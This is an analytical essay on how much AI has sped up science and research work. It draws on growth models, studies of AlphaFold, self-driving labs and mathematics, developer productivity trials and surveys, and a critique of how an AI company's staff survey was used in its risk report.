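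Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any new tasks, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, or 57% if σ is 0.1. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023.

These shares come from asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge when businesses automated them. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines would need to have improved only slightly faster than people, and the main argument would lose most of its support. The exact percentage is therefore not very reliable.

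A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. We would expect this if computing is hard to substitute for everything else. Automation can produce most of an economy's growth without making growth accelerate. As machines get better at one task, the tasks that people still do become the main limit, and the economy needs to automate more of them just to keep growing at the same rate.

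### If AI automates the remaining steps too

People have to decide which disease a screening robot works on and what a compiled program is for. AI might eventually make both kinds of decision. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

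By Brooks's rule, automating half of a project doubles productivity, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Because most of the gain comes from automating the last part of the work, a field could see modest gains for decades and then accelerate sharply within a few years. None of the earlier tools came close to automating a whole research project, so their record can't rule this out. It does show that a large gain on one step is poor evidence of an equally large gain in results.

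Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines gradually take over the production of ideas as well as goods. If machines everywhere keep improving at their historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

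Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, argues that even this is too slow and expects earlier automation to bring growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to how seriously economists take weak links.

Past automation gives a rough idea of how quickly the remaining human tasks might disappear. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, while the computer industry automated about 4.2%. People still do about 19% of the tasks. Reducing that to 10% would take about 38 years at the first rate and 15 at the second. AI may well go faster, since it can take on many kinds of mental work at once, but that claim needs evidence about AI rather than about earlier machines.

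Even an AI that could do every task would not remove all the obstacles that slowed earlier research. It would use up easy problems sooner, as companies that found good drugs for common infections left their successors with harder diseases. It could also draw scientists further towards whatever is cheap to produce, as happened with cancer compounds, though funders could counter this by paying for better laboratory tests. Some steps would still take time however skilled the researcher, such as a trial that has to follow patients for three years.

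Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect on drug discovery in the near term, because it helped mostly with chemistry and because the data on poorly treated diseases were too unreliable to learn from. AI has become far more capable since then, but capability alone can't supply the missing measurements, and Scannell warned that better biological data would be expensive and slow to collect.

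AI could change this most by helping scientists design better laboratory tests. In the earlier example, raising a test's correlation with results in patients from 0.5 to 0.7 would improve the chosen compound slightly more than testing a hundred times as many compounds.

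## What AI has done to scientific output so far

Like the earlier tools, AI has so far increased scientists' output much more than it has demonstrably increased their discoveries. Mathematics is the main exception.

### More papers per scientist

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics in order to study people who use AI rather than those who develop it. A language model classified about 311,000 of the papers, or 0.75%, as using AI methods of any generation, based on their titles and abstracts. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists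 who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

Part of that gap would exist even if AI didn't make researchers more productive. Hao and colleagues can recognise AI users only by their papers, so somebody who publishes a lot has more chances to count as one. Suppose half of all researchers write 10 papers and half write 30, each paper has a 1% chance of using AI, and AI doesn't speed anyone up. Researchers with at least one AI paper would then average 24.6 papers and the rest 19, a gap of 30%. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but two people with the same start can still publish at very different rates later. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause.

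AI's effect on science as a whole is also much smaller than its effect on individual scientists. Even if none of the papers flagged as using AI would exist without it, AI would have raised the total number of papers over the whole period by less than 1%. The flagged share is higher in recent years, though, and the method misses any use of AI that the title and abstract don't reveal.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its farthest paper, which was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues suspect that AI draws scientists towards problems with plenty of data, and worry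 that new questions will be neglected. But the 4.63% difference is small, and a field can advance quickly by concentrating on a few problems, so neither figure shows whether research has sped up or slowed down.

The evidence is clearer for language models that help with writing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They had a model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, and used the differences in word choice to identify later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They counted an author as an adopter from the first such abstract onwards. Adopters posted 36% more papers than similar non-adopters on arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics, computing and related fields, 53% more on bioRxiv,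 which covers biology, and 60% more on SSRN, which covers social science and law.

The gains were largest for researchers who probably found writing in English hardest. Those with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 43% to 89%, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

The timing of adoption may exaggerate these figures, because scientists enter the group of adopters in a month when they post a paper, which is likely to fall in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Neither they nor Hao and colleagues assigned AI to scientists at random, as some trials of coding tools have done.

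At face value, gains of 36% to 60% mean each paper took 27% to 37% less time. If all the time saved came from writing and each paper still contained as much research, the scientists did 36% to 60% more research. If they split the same findings into more papers, or posted weaker ones, they may have done no more research than before.

The study found that, among papers written without a model, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. The reverse was true among papers written with a model. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern. Polished writing has therefore become a poor guide to the quality of the research, but this doesn't prove that the average paper written with AI is worse.

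Comparing scientists who use AI with those who don't will get harder. *This Time Is Different* (2026), which covers 4.8 million publications, finds that generative AI spread through science faster than earlier kinds of AI and more evenly across fields. The scientists who still avoid it may soon be too few and too unusual to serve as a baseline.

### AlphaFold and the research that builds on it

AlphaFold 2, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of proteins. Economists can trace its effects more easily because it performs one well-defined task. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Researchers had published some 130,000 different structures in about fifty years. AlphaFold's predictions became freely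 available in July 2021, and a year later there were more than 200 million. At the old average rate, experiments would have taken about 77,000 years to produce that many structures.

By a count of available structures, structural biology easily passed every published threshold. But *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that laboratories kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold's release. More than 60% of the structures submitted near the end of the study came from data collected after the release, so the laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

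One reason is that predictions can't fully replace experiments. AlphaFold typically predicts a protein's default shape, but a biologist may need to know its shape with a drug attached. Hill and Stein also cite an estimate that about 10% of the amino acids whose positions AlphaFold rates as very certain are meaningfully out of place. Many laboratories now use a prediction as the starting point for interpreting their own measurements, especially for proteins unlike any whose structures were already known.

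Hill and Stein followed about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024 to find out whether AlphaFold helped other biologists. Only about 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold's release. AlphaFold added little information about those proteins but a lot about the rest. The number of papers about proteins without an earlier experimental structure increased by 16% to 25% relative to the number about proteins that had one.

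That is a relative change between two groups of proteins, so total research may not have risen. The solved proteins were few but had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers each as the unsolved ones. Total research on proteins rose by roughly 6% to 14% if work on the solved ones continued as before, but didn't rise at all if biologists just moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones.

Hill and Stein found no increase in early laboratory tests of whether a potential drug binds to one of the newly predicted proteins, though their estimate is imprecise. They suggest that biologists first have to learn what these proteins do and whether they matter in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals.

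*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) estimates that AlphaFold raised the number of experimental structures by 41% for proteins whose entire structure it predicts confidently. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that experiments continued at the same rate, because the estimate also comes from comparing proteins with one another. If laboratories used to solve 100 structures in each of two groups, and now solve 117 in one and 83 in the other, the first group is 41% ahead although the total is still 200.

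Most of the extra experiments were further studies of proteins already in the public archive. The number of such studies rose by 64%. First structures of new proteins did not become more common, and structures with a previously unknown type of fold became rarer. Future AI models will learn from this archive, so they may get better at familiar kinds of protein and remain weak on unfamiliar ones.

*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with other structural biologists. Those who built on AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers. For whole laboratories, the difference in papers was 5.1%. AlphaFold's apparent benefit is therefore much larger when measured in structures than in papers. These results are associations, and Innovation Growth Lab carried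 out the study with support from Google DeepMind.

### Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory combines robots that run experiments with an algorithm that uses the results to choose the next one. Researchers in this field also report "acceleration factors", which they calculate by dividing the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target by the number the algorithm needs. This is a narrower measure than a ratio between two rates of progress. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected the published values and found a median of 6 and a range from 1.3 to 100.

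| Task | Reference method | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Making a metal film (simulated from earlier data) | Random choice | 100 |
| Designing a tough structure, with the algorithm's best result as the target | Evenly spaced designs | 56 |
| The same task, with the reference method's best result as the target | Evenly spaced designs | 18 |
| Choosing a temperature for making a material (simulated) | Human experts | 1.3 |

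The reference method is usually random choice, which is easy to beat. The factor depends on the target, as the two middle rows show. Most of the values come from replaying old data on a computer rather than from new experiments.

Human experts are a better baseline, but few studies use them. The factor of 1.3 comes from a task with only one setting to adjust, and people handle such tasks well. In another study, 50 chemists and an algorithm tried to improve a reaction described by ten variables. The chemists were ahead after five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken them by the fifteenth. The algorithm found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them.

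Cutting the number of experiments sixfold speeds up materials discovery by less than a factor of six, because experiments are only part of the work. If experiments take up half of a project's time, a sixfold cut makes the whole project 1.7 times as fast, and a 1.3-fold cut makes it about 1.1 times as fast. The robots may also perform each experiment faster, which this measure leaves out.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

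None of these studies follows AI's effect all the way from the laboratory to new products. A November 2024 preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, seemed to do so. It described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the preprint reported that researchers with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

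The numbers were believable. The gain was well short of a doubling at every stage, and it shrank as the work moved closer to market, as one would expect if later steps slowed the work.

In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It also asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledged in a footnote, had raised concerns about it with MIT, which then held a confidential review. MIT has not published the findings, citing student privacy laws.

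The European Central Bank, the research service of the US Congress, *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* were among those that had cited the paper by then, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Even after MIT's statement, the European Union's research commissioner appears to have repeated the finding in a speech. Science|Business asked several materials scientists about the commissioner's claim, and none could name another possible source.

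Acemoglu and Autor said they made their view public because the paper was influencing projections of AI's effect on science. Projections from before May 2025 may rest on this paper, directly or through a report that cites it, so anyone using one should check. An estimate based on one company's private data deserves little weight until someone independent has examined the data, even if the estimate looks plausible.

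### What deep learning did to research in computer vision

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, asked how research changes when it relies on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. They studied two tasks in computer vision: naming the main object in a picture and locating several objects in one. Researchers had used the same public tests for years, so progress was easy to measure. The equation is

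growth of technology = A^(θ−1) × S^γ × C^β

where A is the existing level of technology, S is the skill and number of the researchers, and C is the compute they used. The exponents γ and β say how much more progress comes from more researchers and more compute, while θ says how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so Besiroglu and colleagues defined technology as the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Improving a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% raises this ratio from 4 to 9, a gain of 125%. They measured each new model's gain over the older models that researchers in the field were using for comparison. To estimate S, they trained a neural network to predict a paper's citations and its journal's standing from its authors' records. They designed the network to reduce each team to a single number.

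Across 136 models from 2012 to 2021, doubling the compute went with 11% to 13% faster progress (an estimated β of 0.15 to 0.18), and doubling the research team went with 21% to 23% faster progress (an estimated γ of 0.28 to 0.30). By these estimates, a company should spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on compute, depending on the task. In most of American science, equipment of all kinds takes up less than 20% of the budget.

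This matters for growth because a country can add computers much faster than scientists. Better technology makes the economy richer, the richer economy buys more computers, and the computers help scientists improve technology further. In the long run, the model gives

growth of technology = n × (β + γ) / (1 − β − θ)

where n is the growth rate of the population. If all research came to depend on compute as much as computer vision does, American productivity would grow by 2.1% to 2.4% a year. That is 1.7 to 2 times the average of 1.2% between 1948 and 2021.

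This near-doubling is a projection that depends on several assumptions. Computer vision had millions of labelled pictures, and extra compute may help less in fields with little data. Besiroglu and colleagues accept this but expect companies to pay for better data where the research is valuable enough. The formula also describes a rate that the economy would reach only gradually. And because the estimates end in 2021, they provide little evidence about newer models that can do some of the scientists' own work.

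The projected speedup also depends on θ. For the long-run projection, Besiroglu and colleagues set it at 0.5, which means that doubling the level of technology slows further growth by 29% if research effort stays the same. Bloom and colleagues estimated a much steeper decline for the whole economy. In the formula, raising the share of research spending that goes to equipment from 10% to the level estimated for computer vision makes growth 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast if θ is 0.5, but only about 1.6 times as fast if θ is −0.4, which is closer to Bloom and colleagues' estimate.

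### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and computers can check proofs written in a suitable formal language. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with code for checking the proof.

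In November, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer checks.

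Whether this is a doubling or a tenfold gain depends on what one counts. Mathematicians publish tens of thousands of papers a year, so 722 more barely change the total. The number of solved problems has risen far more, but nobody knows how many of the 4,000 problems people would have solved in the same year without AI. If the answer is 200, progress on 372 is nearly a doubling, and if it is 40, the increase is more than ninefold. The lower number seems more likely for problems that specialists had already tried and failed to solve, although some of the 372 are only partly solved. It therefore looks very likely that AI has doubled the rate of solving known problems, and possible that it has raised the rate tenfold.

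It is less clear how long such a rate can last. OpenAI's model went through problems that had built up over many years and solved the ones it could. Running it on the same problems again would probably produce far fewer new solutions. Spread over ten years, 372 problems come to only 37 a year. The pace will hold only if each new model solves problems that the last one couldn't, or if people and machines pose worthwhile new ones just as quickly.

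According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI by late November. This shows how widely mathematicians use AI but not how much faster it makes them, because the AI might have found the central idea or only tidied the text.

In September, before OpenAI's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to treating solved problems as the goal. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

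The number of problems solved used to be a fairly good measure of mathematical understanding, because people who solved a hard problem usually had to develop ideas that others could learn from. Now a model can produce a correct proof, and a computer can confirm it, without anyone understanding it. Mathematicians can study the proof afterwards, and they can use the theorem in other work even if its proof teaches them little. But if solutions now often come without new understanding, ten times as many solutions may bring much less than ten times as much understanding.

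A better test would be whether mathematicians use the methods in these proofs on other problems, but that will take years to see.

### Fields that depend on experiments and trials

AI can now take some mathematical problems from question to checked answer. In drug research, Hill and Stein expect clinical trials to remain a major bottleneck even if AI automates more of the earlier work. By Brooks's rule, if finding the compound takes two of the ten years it takes to develop a drug, an AI that found it instantly would make development only 1.25 times as fast.

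Even if its projects still take eight years, an industry can double its yearly output by running twice as many at once. But it then needs the money and patients for twice as many trials, which better compounds alone don't provide.

AI could do more by helping companies choose drugs that work. If it raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs. None of the studies of AlphaFold shows such an effect, though it is too early to expect one.

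## Measuring how much AI speeds up individual researchers

Evaluators have tried to measure how much AI speeds up researchers with randomised trials, surveys and activity records. The results range from tasks that took 19% longer with AI in early 2025 to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026. AI improved a great deal between those dates, but the methods also err in different directions. Most of the data come from programmers, so they are better evidence about the coding in an AI researcher's job than about choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

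### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides when people may use AI, so the work they do with it should be about as hard as the work they do without it. The best-known trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested tools from early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code.

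The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided for each task whether they could use AI. If so, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, using AI to write longer code or split one job into three wouldn't count as getting more done.

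Across 246 tasks, programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had forecast a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Several of these were specific to the setting, so the result never applied to programming in general. It also provides little evidence about current models, whose time horizons are many times longer. The gap of 39 percentage points between the effect programmers perceived and the effect measured still matters because companies continue to rely on their staff's impressions.

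METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time spent on tasks by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One programmer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

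A trial can miss a large effect if participants leave out even a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the ninth takes 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 36 hours to 18, which doubles the programmer's speed. If the programmer leaves out the ninth task to avoid having to do it by hand, the trial will show no effect from AI. One participant described avoiding this kind of task.

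METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, made deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and programmers and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. That is far from a doubling, but the assumptions are based on gains among programmers who took part, and those who refused may have gained more.

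The second trial had another problem that better recruitment wouldn't solve. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent did their task, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken them.

### Surveys

Survey respondents don't have to give up AI, but they have to imagine what they would have done without it. Their answers depend heavily on whether the question is about speed or value. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI, and the site would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the academic worked 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would not have spent three weeks building the site by hand, and it may add almost nothing to the research.

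METR therefore distinguishes the time AI saves on the tasks people would have done anyway, the time it saves on the tasks they do now that they have it, and the gain in the value of their work. In the hypothetical laboratory, the gain in value lay between the two time savings, and *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that this holds in general. A trial with a fixed list of tasks measures something closer to the first saving, and METR suspects that Anthropic's staff have been reporting the second. A trial could then underestimate the gain in value and a survey could overestimate it, even if every participant answered accurately.

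In its own survey of technical workers, METR asked about value in three ways: how many months respondents would have needed to produce last month's work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The first and third questions should have given matching answers but didn't, which suggests that people find such questions hard. On one of the value questions, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

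The figure for March 2025 is about what the programmers in METR's first trial had expected, but their work actually took longer with AI. The two groups did different work, so this doesn't prove that the survey's respondents were wrong, but METR found other reasons to doubt their answers. Its own staff, who know about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

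Anthropic has surveyed its staff repeatedly. It combined a 2025 survey, which had 132 respondents according to METR, with interviews and records of how employees used its coding tool, Claude Code. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it relied on 16 people, whose estimates of their productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. Because the group was so small, removing one answer of 700% would lower the mean to 115%, from well above a doubling to close to one.

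In April, Anthropic polled about 130 people on Slack about Claude Mythos Preview and reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Polling that many people reduces the influence of any one person, but Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had not made clear what it meant by "productivity" or how much it believed the number, and had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey. If the staff meant speed on the tasks they now do, the gain in the value of their work could be much smaller.

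### How Anthropic used a survey of 16 people to judge risk

Anthropic also used the survey on Opus 4.6 as its main evidence that the model could not automate research. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met this threshold, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

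METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, criticises almost every part of the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero, so even 16 identical answers could not show that the risk was very low. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling out the higher risk level, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

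Five of the 16 initially gave a higher probability. Anthropic contacted only those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Still, following up only on the answers that suggest danger can only lower the result. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this person as a "no".

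METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field. METR also argued that Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction, research could become much faster even if the model could not fully replace a researcher.

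### Activity records

Records show what people did, so nobody has to remember or imagine it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues can review before merging it.

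The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active programmers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by comparing each programmer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracting the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The gain was about 12% when people first adopted AI and grew as they used it more.

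The true effect could be higher, because subtracting the change among colleagues also removes any benefit that AI brought to everyone at once, such as automatic code review. It could also be lower, since the most productive programmers may have used AI more because they had more to do. Estimates of the average gain after adoption from other statistical methods range from 14% to 42%.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase doesn't seem to come from people splitting one change into two to meet the official target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. But He and colleagues had no measure of the extra code's value.

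The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (stores of code) created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, a gain not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which experienced programmers worked on large, mature projects. Researchers who write a lot of new code for short experiments may gain more than those who maintain an old training system.

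*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured later stages of the work, closer to the user. It covered more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Many people who seem not to use AI may use it privately, so the study matched each adopter with a similarly active programmer from the same week one year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

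| Output | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The increase shrank most between lines of code and files, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, as Kwa does, that researcher uplift is above 2.

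Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy. Suppose that, before AI, 1% more code led to about 0.5% more pull requests. With an elasticity of 0.25, even an unlimited supply of code would multiply pull requests by only

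(1 / (1 − 0.5))^(0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 1.26

if people put no more effort into the later stage. In practice, they can move time there from coding, and newer tools also help at that stage, so the real limit is higher.

There is less evidence of a benefit to users. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large marketplaces for apps and other software, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the marketplaces. A growing share of new apps attracted hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

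These figures don't carry over directly to an AI laboratory. Much of its code is for internal use, and an experiment can produce a useful result without anyone releasing software. The low figure for releases may therefore understate how much AI speeds up researchers there.

The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,097 programmers, estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

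### Review as the new bottleneck

At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that any colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a colleague commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests with such comments therefore grew only about 1.7-fold.

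The merge rate stayed about the same, and programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but these measures would not detect defects that take longer to appear or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. The rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", the contributors who automate most heavily, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had AI agents.

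How much human review a company keeps can change the measured uplift as much as the AI does. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing to two hours. With full review, each change takes four hours of human time instead of eight, so people are twice as productive. If the company drops human review, each change takes two hours and people appear to be four times as productive. Part of that second doubling may be lost later, when somebody has to spend time finding the errors.

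### A credible measurement in 2027

A trial does not have to be very large to detect a doubling. If the confidence interval from METR's first trial is the usual 95% one, its standard error was about 0.08 on a natural-log scale. Doubling someone's speed is a change of 0.69 on that scale, almost nine standard errors. A trial of about 250 tasks could therefore easily distinguish a factor of 2 from no effect, and probably from 1.4, as long as people did the tasks they were given. Trial designers should put most of their effort into making sure that participants do.

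An AI company has an advantage over METR because it can make a trial part of its employees' normal work. Research managers would list the projects planned for the next few months, including planning and analysis as well as coding. An outside evaluator would then draw projects from the list at random, so that nobody could withhold those on which AI helps most. METR suggests short, intensive experiments, which people may tolerate better than months of working without AI. Abandoned projects would have to stay in the results as unfinished, because dropping them would make work without AI look faster than it is.

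Most of the trials could compare this year's AI with last year's, because employees are less likely to refuse older tools than a ban on AI. If people were 1.5 times as productive with 2027 tools as with 2026 tools, and an earlier trial had found the same gain from 2025 tools to 2026 tools, the total gain since 2025 would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times. This would require keeping old models running, and errors in the individual estimates would compound when multiplied. The company could measure how much the 2025 tools had already contributed by having a smaller group work without any AI, though by 2027 some of that group might be out of practice at working without it.

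Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research, and several of them would fit into this design:

- **Comparative trials.** They recommend comparing people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on the same research tasks. If AI alone did as well as people with AI, measuring how much it helps each researcher would no longer capture most of its contribution.
- **Time records.** Software would record how long researchers spend on coding, experiments, meetings and checking AI's work. This would help when people supervise several agents at once, although it can't show how much mental effort the checking takes.
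- **Defects.** Evaluators would record errors in AI-generated work, how serious they were, when somebody found them, and how much human review the work had received. To compare the groups fairly, auditors would have to examine a random sample of human and AI work equally closely some months later.
- **Staff surveys.** These are cheap enough to repeat every quarter. METR advises asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of only the people using the tools.
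- **Compute efficiency.** The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance would show whether the laboratory's results are improving faster too.

The surveys would be much more useful if the people in the trial answered them before seeing its results. To METR's knowledge, its first trial is the only study that has measured both self-reports and real effects for the same people on the same scale. If staff in 2027 reported a speedup of 3x and the trial measured 2x, the company could roughly correct its next few surveys. It would need to repeat the trial as the tools changed, because people might not keep exaggerating by the same amount.

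Experiments should measure both the time a team takes, including review, and the value of its results, as judged by senior researchers who don't know which tools the team used. Each group should have the same total computing budget, including what its AI assistants use. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per programmer in nine months. That is still little compared with a salary, but in an AI laboratory, large teams of agents could use chips that would otherwise run experiments.

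The company and the evaluator should agree on the measure, the baseline tools and the analysis before the trial starts, and the evaluator should be free to publish the result whatever it is. When METR reviewed the February risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it did not. The company has good reasons to keep some details secret, especially about defects, but it could redact those details without controlling the conclusion.

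With the precision of METR's first trial, a measured factor of 2 would have a confidence interval of about 1.7 to 2.3. If the judges also found the work equally valuable and the auditors found no more defects, the result would be good evidence that researcher uplift had reached about 2. A doubling in pull requests or in what employees report would be much weaker evidence.

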